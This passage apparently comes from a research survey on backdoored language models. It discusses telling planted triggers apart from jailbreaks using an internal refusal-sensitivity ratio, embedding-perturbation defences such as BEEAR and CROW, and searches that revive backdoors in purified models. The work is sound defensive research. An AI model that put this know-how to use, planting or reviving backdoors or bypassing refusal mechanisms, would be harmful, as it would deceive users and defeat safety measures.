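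A payload that clean models almost never produce is a better marker. One example is the shell command in Fu and Gao's experiment, which the base model produced for none of the 1,000 test prompts. Even then, a search could find a prompt that asks the model to repeat the command. The experimenter would have to exclude prompts that contain or describe the payload and run the same search on a clean model.

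Hughes and colleagues propose looking inside the model to separate triggers from jailbreaks. They calculate a number $\sigma_1$, which measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the influence of the model's weights on its refusal signal. For a candidate string $c$, they compare the prompt containing it, $x_c$, with the plain prompt $x_\varnothing$:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

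A low ratio suggests that the string makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism. Most of the random strings with a high attack success rate had ratios above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers had lower ones. The politicians' names that were effective without being planted had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, which supports the view that they worked through the backdoor.

The published comparison gives only one averaged point for the planted triggers of each model size, so it doesn't show how much individual backdoors vary. A jailbreak that switches off refusal directly might also have a low ratio. The method would be worth trying on strings found in purified models, but it would first need testing on purified models without a revived backdoor, because purification alone may change the ratio.

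### Perturbing embeddings

An experimenter who can change the embeddings directly can use the image method almost unchanged, including a norm that limits the size of the change. BEEAR, a defense from 2024, uses this approach. Kim and colleagues describe it as finding perturbations of the embeddings that make the model give unwanted responses, then fine-tuning the model to respond safely despite them. This is similar to the adversarial unlearning in i-BAU and SAU, but it perturbs embeddings instead of pixels.

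Users cannot type a perturbation of the embeddings. An attacker who could add one would already control the software that runs the model, and would have easier ways to misuse it. Reviving the backdoor this way therefore doesn't show that any prompt can revive it.

A failed search doesn't show that prompts are safe either, unless the search could move the embeddings very far. In a hypothetical example, two tokens' embeddings are 1 apart and the search can move each embedding by up to 0.1. Even if no perturbation within that limit restores the planted behaviour, replacing one token with the other might, because it moves the embedding ten times as far.

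CROW, a later defense, also perturbs embeddings during training and encourages consecutive layers to have similar activations. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the average ASR with the original triggers after CROW was 5% on Gemma-3-4B, which lost considerable ability, and 63% on Qwen3-4B. There, CROW nearly eliminated one insult backdoor, with an ASR of 0.5%, but left the two code backdoors at 87% and 95.5%. So training against perturbed embeddings doesn't reliably disable even the original trigger, which is an ordinary prompt. To connect perturbed embeddings to text prompts, one could search for a perturbation that revives a purified model's backdoor, replace each perturbed embedding with that of the nearest token, and test whether the resulting text also revives the backdoor.
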